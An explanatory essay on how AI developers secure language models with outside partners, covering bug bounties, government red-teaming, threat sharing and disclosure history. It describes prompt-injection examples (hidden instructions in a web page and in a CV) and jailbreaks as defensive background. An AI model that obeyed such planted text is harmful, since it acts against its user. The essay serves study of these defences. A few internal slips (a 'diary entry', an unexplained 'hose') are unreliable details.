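# How AI companies work with governments, police, outside testers and bug reporters to secure language models

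## What is there to secure, and why does it take outside partners?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chatbots and coding assistants, and to other businesses to build into their own products. Securing a model means keeping intruders out and preventing its users, or text in the documents it processes, from causing it to do harm. Companies get outside help with this work. Government institutes test models, hired specialists and unpaid researchers look for weaknesses, competitors warn each other about attackers, and companies occasionally give a user's details to the police.

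AI companies need outside partners partly because the job is so large. In *FLARE-AI*, a survey of the channels people use to report problems with AI, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their own systems, especially when customers use them in settings nobody anticipated during development. More staff would help with that, but they could not supply knowledge held by someone who cannot freely share it, such as a weapons laboratory with classified files or a rival firm that recently observed the same attacker.

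### The parts of a deployed system

The main thing to secure is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that they record the strength of the connections between the nodes of the model's network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A thief would want the weights most, because anyone with a copy can run the model on other computers, where the developer can neither watch it nor switch it off. A control can fail even when nothing is stolen, for example when an engineer saves a copy of the weights to a shared folder and forgets to restrict who can open it. OpenAI lists stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies among its protections for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, which gives up every control that depends on running the model themselves.

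A model's safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account controls that stop people from misusing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of them. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (AI systems that sort content into harmful and harmless) check the traffic, and the company searches past use for signs of abuse. The model applies stricter refusal rules to accounts that look riskier. In OpenAI's own test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to extract forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one attempt in twelve for the other layers to catch.

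Safeguards can also fail by blocking too much. Anthropic runs a classifier to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. When events in the Middle East put such weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A later step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless.

A product includes more than a model and its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. These tools let the model's output change things outside the chat, such as a file or a calendar. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a web page about a concert and add the date to a calendar. The page contains an invisible instruction for any AI system to name the event "Bananas", and the assistant follows it. The wrong name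 does no harm beyond slightly reducing the user's confidence in the product.

User accounts hold conversations, payment details and often a connection to the user's other services. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* repeats OpenAI's example of a flaw that would let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click. A researcher can demonstrate such a flaw harmlessly by clicking the link and landing in a second account that she set up for the test. The flaw need not involve the language model, and a webmail provider could have the same one.

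The last part often belongs to somebody else. A shop may build its customer-service chatbot on another company's AI system and write its own code to connect the chatbot to its records. If that code fetches the wrong order, the chatbot will tell one customer what another customer bought, even though the model and its filters work correctly. A developer who tested only the model would never find the problem. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that much current testing has this gap because red teams, the people who attack a system with permission to find its flaws, concentrate on the model and miss failures that arise between the model, its users and its surroundings.

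### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

The broadest term for these problems is "flaw", which Longpre and colleagues use for any condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets a person or an event violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not anyone has come to harm. It covers accidents as well as attacks, so the over-eager nuclear filter and the shop's faulty code are both flaws.

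A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break the security of a system, such as the one-click account takeover. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note only that security professionals prefer the first term and safety engineers the second. Bengio and colleagues include a malicious actor in their glossary's definition, which is more useful because a company responds differently when somebody is trying to cause the failure.

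An incident is an event in which a system actually causes harm, loss or a breach of policy. The shop's code contained a flaw from the start, but the incident happened only when a customer read about the hose.

Two more terms are specific to language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so one discovery can defeat a whole set of rules. The person who types a jailbreak is misusing the system, whereas the user is the victim of a prompt injection. Somebody plants text in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the text makes the model act against the user's wishes. The diary entry called "Bananas" was a prompt injection.

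Software companies were dealing with vulnerabilities and incidents, such as leaked files, hijacked accounts and misdirected customer records, long before language models existed. Flaws in the broad sense were only partly familiar. When a chatbot gives bad mental health advice, one of the harms Longpre and Appel list in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, there may be no attacker and no faulty line of code to correct. Jailbreaks have no close precedent in ordinary software. Prompt injection's apparent resemblance to an older software problem misleads people.

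Prompt injection seems like a version of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the commands in advance so that nothing a visitor types can become one. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models can't be fixed the same way. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it. At that level there is no difference between an instruction and a document. Developers can mark the CV as untrusted and train the model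 to give such passages less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away, and that designers should limit the damage instead. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing material from some party should keep only the privileges that party would have. An assistant that reads emails from strangers should therefore not be able to do anything its owner wouldn't let a stranger do. If David C is right, no single fix will end prompt injection, and companies will need people to keep looking for new variants for as long as they sell the product.

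### Who can see what

The developer starts with the best information about its model and how people use it. It has the weights (as do others if it publishes them), the design of the safeguards, the account records and usually the logs of what people asked. It can also act at once, by retraining a model or closing an account. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). But account records may not identify the person using the account, and the logs don't show what happens outside the conversation. A developer may see somebody draft a fraudulent email without learning whether anyone received it.

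Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a service that keeps even the logs used to detect misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic runs the detection but none of its employees review the flagged material. This suits banks, law firms and drug companies because rules restrict who may read their files, and their own staff already have clearance. A bank can also tell whether a burst of questions about its payment system came from an attacker or from its own auditors, which the provider may not be able to do. Anthropic says that more than 100 customers helped with the design, though Help Net Security cautions that these were large buyers who chose to take part.

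Governments hold knowledge that no private company may lawfully collect. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration knows which questions would matter to a bomb-maker, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic had its users' conversations, which it had a duty to protect. The agency's staff spent a year attacking Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification that the company could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a nuclear classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, and the agency checked whether the labels were right. This let them develop the classifier without the agency opening its files or Anthropic sharing users' conversations.

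In that test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons questions, whereas Anthropic itself calls nuclear conversations rare in real use. The harmless prompts, about a quarter of a few hundred, were too few to rule out one false alarm in every hundred harmless conversations, and the classifier did raise false alarms on live traffic. The exercise does show that two parties with secrets can build something together that neither could have built alone.

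Governments also have legal powers. Depending on the country and the law, they can demand documents, impose penalties or restrict a product. Police can seek a warrant, seize a phone, question a suspect and make an arrest. A company can only ban an account, and banned users sometimes return. In October 2025, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that had come back after earlier action against it. But police do not routinely see private chatbot conversations, so they often won't know about a threat made in one unless the company or someone else tells them.

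The same Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently for use in other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts, and another company presumably saw the videos being made. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a later report in the series, describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. In such cases each developer sees only part of the operation, and the purpose of a request that looks innocent in one company's logs may become clear only when compared with the other's. OpenAI had already acknowledged in June 2025 that it was only one part of the AI world, and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that gave a fuller picture.

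Independent researchers number in the thousands, by Longpre and Appel's estimate. They have no privileged view, but they bring languages, professions and habits of mind that a single company's staff will lack, and the company can't tell them to drop a line of inquiry. Longpre and Appel are campaigning for such researchers and could be expected to rate them highly, but the companies say much the same. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports, while expert teams use deep technical knowledge to find subtle attacks. When OpenAI brought in researchers from the security firm Cathedral in November 2026, it likewise cited their different expertise and ways of finding weaknesses. But large numbers of participants can also cause problems. Clubic reports that the open-source project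 curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable submissions, some of them written with AI.

### What partners exchange

An outside tester first needs access, which can be limited or extensive. A member of the public sees only the finished product and its refusals, but Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models with no safeguards and with all of them, early prototypes of its filters, and the scores that the filters assigned to each attempt. With the scores, a tester can see which failed attacks came closer to working and try to improve them. The same access would help a criminal, so companies reserve it for people they have reason to trust.

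AI companies and their outside partners can send each other reports of flaws, descriptions of attackers or lists of warning signs, but this information often doesn't reach everyone it should. Many flaws are transferable, meaning they appear in several developers' systems, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The researcher who found the flaw has to notify each company separately, unless this is done by a clearinghouse (a body that checks the reports it receives and passes them to everyone affected).

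Bug bounties pay outside researchers for time and skill they could use to earn a living elsewhere. OpenAI now advertises rewards of up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), although Clubic points out that the figure is an illustration and that nobody has received that amount.

Legal protection costs the company little and can matter more to a researcher than payment. Terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", phrases that, read broadly, cover much ordinary testing. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre and Appel argue that without one, some researchers will not disclose what they find.

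The main arrangements between AI companies and outsiders combine these four things in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the company gives | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure programme: a published channel and rules for reporting flaws | Sometimes legal protection | Information about flaws |
| Bug bounty: a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports | Money, often with legal protection | Information about flaws, in larger numbers |
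| Contracted red team | Access and money | Information about flaws that take time and skill to find |
| Testing by a government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Access, and information about safeguards | Information about flaws, informed by national security expertise |
| Threat sharing with rivals, customers and governments | Information about attackers | Information about attackers |
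| Police referral: a company's own decision to report a user | Information about the user | Nothing certain, though the police may act |
| Incident notification | Information about the event | Nothing certain, beyond meeting a legal or contractual duty |

A company that sends a police referral or an incident notice hands over information and, unlike in other kinds of cooperation, cannot count on getting anything useful back. Its motive has to be a legal duty, concern for a possible victim, or fear of criticism if people later learn that it knew and said nothing.

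## What did software security learn about outside reporters, rival firms and the state?

Most of these arrangements are older than chatbots. Software companies started with almost no system for handling flaws, and spent about thirty years arguing over who may look for them, who should hear of them and how soon. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It got in through bugs in common programs and easily guessed passwords, and by the usual estimate it overloaded about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. The administrators fighting it had no agreed place to send what they learned. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set one up. This became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which takes reports of flaws, passes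 them to the software's makers and publishes warnings.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In its early years CERT/CC usually published nothing about a flaw until the software's vendor had a fix, and the vendor could take as long as it liked. Impatient researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, where they immediately posted full details of flaws, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that a vendor that can keep a flaw quiet has no reason to hurry, and that users who know about it can at least switch the faulty program off. Vendors answered that the posts helped criminals attack users. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010), a post by Google's security team, calls immediate publication "full disclosure" and contrasts it with "responsible disclosure", in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes when the fix comes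 out, or later. The weakness of responsible disclosure is that the vendor sets the date. Google's team suggested a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. In the same week Microsoft dropped the word "responsible", which implied that researchers who followed other practices were irresponsible, and adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure".

Some companies responded to researchers with legal action. In 2005 Cisco and the security firm that employed Michael Lynn went to court over his conference talk on a flaw in Cisco's routers, and workers cut the pages out of the printed proceedings. Bugcrowd, which has an interest because it runs bounty programmes, blames unclear law for legal threats and even jail for well-meaning hackers. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors only in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith research. Legal threats did not fix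 the flaws, and they gave the next person who found one a reason to post it anonymously.

The compromise that lasted was to give vendors a deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, normally whether or not a fix existed. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) tested whether publication makes vendors release patches sooner, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. It estimated the chance that a vendor without a patch would release one at any given moment. Publication raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies with closed code. The published flaws were not chosen at random, so differences between flaws may explain some of the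 effect, but the effect is large and a second data set gave a similar result.

A deadline works only if both sides agree on which flaw it covers. In the 1990s, two security products could list the same bug under different names, and a customer could not tell whether she had one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw one number. Many vendors now assign numbers for their own products. The list worked because it was free, it favoured no vendor and each entry needed only a number, a short description and a reference. Its main weakness is that it depends on one government for funding. In April 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, extended the contract only hours before it was due to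 run out.

International standards for handling vulnerability reports followed. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company should receive reports and publish advice, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between: checking the report, finding the cause and building a fix. The standards guide companies that have decided to accept reports, but they can't make a company accept them.

### One disclosure from report to publication

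In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a fake site even when they typed their bank's web address correctly. The flaw was in the system's design, so products from many competing vendors shared it.

Kaminsky first told Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used name-server software. They then had to work out who else needed to know, a task that coordinators such as CERT/CC can help with. On 31 March, sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed on a fix that made answers much harder to forge. They also agreed on a single release date, because the first vendor to patch would have exposed the customers of all the others. The vendors built and tested their patches in secret for about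 three months. They released them together on 8 July, under one CVE number and with a CERT/CC advisory that listed the affected products.

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until his conference talk on 6 August, so that administrators would have about a month to install the patches. They got only thirteen days, because another researcher guessed the method in public and a security firm that already knew it posted a full explanation by mistake. Attack code appeared soon afterwards.

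So rivals kept a serious secret for months, and it came out less than two weeks after the public learned there was something to find. The vendors had the same reason to stay quiet and a date on which the silence would end. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, found something compatible with this in a larger sample: vendors patched sooner when more companies shared the flaw, including companies outside their own market. (A flaw shared by several language models is harder to coordinate, since there may be no patch for everyone to release on the day.)

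### The ninety-day clock

Most disclosures involve one finder and one vendor, and the usual problem is a slow vendor. In 2014 Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix the flaws it found. Its *reporting transparency* page lists flaws in Apple's macOS and image-handling software that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The page names the company and the product but gives no details of how the flaws work. According to CyberScoop, the team began listing reports within a week of filing them in July 2025, partly to help companies that build other firms' code into their products and may not notice when a fix becomes available.

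Google's Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times. At first it might publish a flaw as soon as a fix came out. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when the vendor finished early, to encourage thorough patches and give people time to install them, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2021 it added 30 days after the patch for the same purpose. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor got seven days if attackers were already using a flaw, with a possible three-day grace period. Other teams, including Facebook's, copied the basic deadline, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

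On 13 November 2026 Project Zero stopped allowing an extra month after a patch before publishing. It now publishes on day 90 whether or not a fix exists, and the period will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) attributes the change to language models. They help attackers find bugs, so somebody else is more likely to discover the same one during the 90 days. They also turn patches into attacks so quickly that the team now assumes attacks can begin as soon as a patch is released, so waiting another month protects nobody. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate over individually.

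Older research supports the point about patches. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks on it spiked and then declined. Attackers were already studying patches to find flaws twenty years ago, and they have become faster since.

Vendors may not be able to keep up. Before Project Zero set the schedule, it consulted the companies it reports the most bugs to. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), they feared that a sudden change would hand unfixed bugs to attackers, that they would have to fix Project Zero's bugs before worse ones reported by other people, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted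 in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up. Anthropic is nevertheless making a similar cut for the flaws it finds in other people's software, from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. The ITPro article also reports that the security firm VulnCheck has counted 100,000 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

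The old 90-day deadline worked because vendors could not negotiate an exemption and because a flaw had a fair chance of staying secret that long. If Silvanovich is right, the deadline is still firm but a flaw no longer has that chance. A shorter deadline then makes sense for a large company with engineers to spare, but a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings may not be able to fix the flaw before the attack becomes public.

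### Paying for bugs

In October 1995 Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who found bugs in a test version of its web browser. Few companies copied it for years. Mozilla began paying $500 for serious bugs in 2004, and brokers began buying flaws from researchers, some to pass on to vendors and some to sell to governments. In 2009 three well-known researchers announced that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, Facebook set up a programme in 2011, and Microsoft, which had long declined to pay, followed in 2013. By then HackerOne and Bugcrowd were running programmes for companies that did not want to sort the reports themselves.

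The US Defense Department made the practice respectable. Its Hack the Pentagon trial let more than 1,400 registered people attack a handful of public websites for about four weeks in the spring of 2016. Over 250 of them filed reports, and the department accepted 138 as valid and new. It spent about $150,000, half of it on rewards. The defence secretary, Ash Carter, said that hiring a firm to do the same job would have cost more than $1 million, but he was announcing the trial's success, so his comparison deserves some caution. The department had also made the trial easier by choosing sites that held nothing secret, vetting the participants, and telling them in advance what they could attack. Later that year it opened a permanent channel for reports about its public websites, but did not pay for them.

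Browsers provide better evidence on cost. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for bugs in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bugs and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $1,160 and $3,000 each. Outsiders in these programmes found 28% of the patched flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Mozilla paid a fixed sum, while Google usually paid little and occasionally a lot, and the chance of a large prize seems to have attracted people. The two browsers differ in other ways, so the prizes do not explain all of the difference in results. Either company could have hired only a small team of full-time researchers with the same money.

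Walshe and Simpson (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*. Using records from two bounty platforms, they found that an average programme cost less per year than two extra software engineers. Staff also have to read and check the reports, so a company that compares only the rewards with a salary will underestimate the total cost.

Raising rewards increases the number of valid reports only slightly. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used data from HackerOne to estimate the elasticity of valid reports with respect to price at between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that raises its rewards by 10% should expect 1% or 2% more valid reports. They also found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age, presumably because people have already found the easy bugs. Hackers evidently want other things as well, such as practice, reputation and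 a reply. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, review earlier research in which bounty hunters complain repeatedly of slow responses, arguments over severity and thin feedback. An early study of programme rules stressed the need for clear, readable ones. A hunter who cannot find out which bugs are in scope may spend a week on one that earns no reward. Walshe's later work on disclosure policies, which Piao and colleagues build on, divides them into twelve elements, including scope, rules of engagement, legal terms and how the company sets rewards.

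Bounty programmes have always received poor reports, and AI has made the problem worse. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that its bounty programme now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times longer, because AI agents both find the bugs and write them up. For reports submitted from 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish those that earned $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix, so that bug hunters can learn from good examples. This may improve the best reports, but I don't expect it to reduce duplicates, because an agent costs so little to run that it can file reports even when a reward is very unlikely. A bounty is worthwhile when checking a report takes much less work than finding the bug would have, and cheap machine-written reports reduce that advantage.

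### How rival firms share warnings

Competing companies face attacks from the same criminals. In 1998 President Clinton signed a directive that encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and the banks had theirs running the following year. If a bank notices a wave of fraudulent emails that link to a fake login page, its staff can send the page's address to the centre with a label showing how widely the warning may be shared: red for the named recipients only, amber for members who need it, green for the wider community and clear for anybody. The centre's analysts can remove the bank's name, compare the report with others and send it to the other banks, which can then block the page before their own customers see it.

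Banks share reports of attacks through industry centres because customers frightened by fraud at one bank may stop trusting online banking in general, and because a member can report an attack without telling its rivals who was hit. Members are always tempted to use others' reports without sharing their own. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, used an economic model to show that, without some added incentive, each firm will try to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Centres counter this with membership fees and with the embarrassment of being known as a member that shares nothing. Embarrassment works best in a sector small enough for the security chiefs to know each other.

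Governments take part through separate councils. In July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up a framework for these councils, called ANCHOR-CI. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes it as building on an earlier advisory council. It brings together officials and owners of infrastructure such as power stations and hospitals, by sector and by region. Its initial term is two years, which is a short time for members to build trust.

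Microsoft's Active Protections Program, begun in 2008, gives makers of antivirus and similar products descriptions of flaws shortly before Microsoft patches them. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and attackers compare the old code with the new to find the flaws. The early descriptions let security products recognise attacks on the day the patch comes out, but they are dangerous if they leak. Members therefore sign a confidentiality agreement, and Microsoft can expel them. It expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 after attack code leaked. In July 2025, when hackers broke into SharePoint servers around the time of a patch, Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked again. Nobody has publicly proved that it was the source, but Microsoft then stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries, including China, that require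 companies to report flaws to the government. Early warning can only work among companies that are legally free to keep it secret, because a confidentiality agreement offers little protection when a member's own country requires disclosure.

At the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, analysts from banks, shops and technology companies work alongside FBI agents, compare what they have seen and pass on cases that look big enough to investigate. Keith Mularski, an FBI agent based there, spent about two years undercover on DarkMarket, a forum where criminals traded stolen card numbers, and ended up running it. The FBI counted 56 arrests when the operation became public in 2008. Sitting in the same room helped, since an agent could ask a bank's fraud analyst what a file meant without sending a formal request. It also helped that the companies were the victims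 and wanted arrests, whereas an AI company that reports one of its own users is in a less comfortable position.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Company lawyers were often less willing than engineers to share security information. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* lists their worries: a competitor or journalist might get the information through a public records request, the company might lose intellectual property rights, a regulator might use the information against it, or sharing it might violate somebody's privacy. Rival companies that share information with each other also have to consider antitrust law.

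The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 dealt with most of this. It lets companies share information about threats and defences with each other and with the federal government, and protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they follow the Act's rules. Public records laws don't apply to the information they share. Taking part is voluntary, but companies that do must remove personal information from what they share. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) also describes a system for exchanging this information, called Automated Indicator Sharing. A member connects a server to its security equipment and receives signs of attack, such as the address of a malicious website, directly from the government's server. It can send its own findings back the same way.

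Legal protection did not guarantee that much information would be shared. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important federal contributor stopped sending them. Most of the indicators came from government agencies. A company that is protected from lawsuits may still see no reason to use a feed that contains little information.

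As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December. Congress wrote it to last ten years and has since let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September created the current extension, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035, but the Senate's version is stuck. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to open debate on it failed, 50 to 46. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal unless it bans officials from pressing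 social media companies to restrict speech. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports talks on another stopgap that would last into late March. Earlier stopgaps have extended the Act.

The two lapses are limited evidence of how much the protection matters, because the longer one lasted only six weeks and firms that had shared for years could reasonably expect Congress to renew the law. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. Trade associations gave a stronger warning in a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). They said a lapse would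 endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and patch vulnerabilities. Established sharing survived a short interruption, but it is less clear whether a company that has never shared would start without the protection. Daniel's remark about newcomers is the only evidence here on that question.

The Act does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could be read to cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another model on its answers.

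### When the state keeps the flaw for itself

Governments also look for software flaws to exploit, and a spy agency that reports one to the vendor loses a way into its targets' computers. The US handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which began in secret around 2010. In 2014, the White House denied that it had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Michael Daniel, then the president's cybersecurity coordinator, publicly described how officials decide whether to disclose a flaw. The White House published the rules in November 2017.

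Under those rules, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor and the public submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which alerts the other agencies within one working day. Those agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. The ones that do then discuss whether to disclose it or keep it secret, and a board decides. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, as well as the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy, State and Homeland Security. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, what the government could learn by exploiting it, and how American companies and foreign relations would be affected if the secret came out. If they can't agree, they vote. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should be told within seven working days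 where possible. The board reviews any flaw it keeps secret each year.

Whether a government should keep a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely somebody else is to find it, and the two best-known estimates disagree. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated from a private collection of more than 200 previously secret flaws that outsiders found 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among some 4,300 publicly recorded flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered. The gap makes sense because professionals who stockpile flaws choose obscure ones, while many people hunt for bugs in browsers and phones. Both figures predate AI bug-hunting, and Project Zero and Anthropic now say that rediscovery is becoming more common. If so, keeping a flaw secret is riskier for a government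 than it was in 2017.

When a government keeps a software flaw secret so that it can exploit it, others can steal the attack code and use it, as happened in 2017. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows, known as EternalBlue, for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack code, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. The group published the code in April. In May the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the patch.

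The process also has gaps. It exempts some flaws that the government gets under agreements with outside parties, and in 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method it had bought to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone because it had not bought the technical details. The NSA has said that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that percentage doesn't show whether the rest were trivial or as serious as EternalBlue. The first official count, for the 2023 fiscal year, gives 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which the government had withheld in earlier years, but not the number still withheld.

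The arrangement works for a company only to the extent that it believes the defenders on the board sometimes win, and it can't check whether they do. CERT/CC had less of this problem because it had no use of its own for the flaws people sent it.

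## How does a language-model flaw differ from a software bug, and where should it be reported?

CERT/CC now handles reports about AI systems as well as ordinary software. Its procedures rely on an engineer being able to reproduce a flaw, repair it and confirm that the repair worked. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) considered how well this would work for machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. As a thought experiment, they imagined giving machine-learning flaws CVE numbers. With language models, problems arise before anyone assigns a number, because two people who try the same attack may get different results.

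### Why a model is harder to check and repair

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a company can confirm most bugs by following the reporter's steps. But a language model chooses its words partly at random. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when the staff who check reports can't reproduce a failure, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens about once in a hundred tries. In the last case, a reviewer who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure, and needs about 300 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

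Longpre and Appel therefore want reporters to state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Somebody then has to decide what rate is too high. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, the organisers of a public testing exercise told participants what the model was for, required statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes. A company can also change its model without telling users, so a flaw may disappear before anybody else checks it.

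CSET's *Securing AI*, a 2022 report from a Georgetown University think tank, recommends that people who report machine-learning flaws include a working demonstration. Defenders can often tell that ordinary software has a flaw without exploiting it, but this seems harder to do with machine learning. For some jailbreaks, the demonstration is itself dangerous, since it may be a set of instructions for a weapon.

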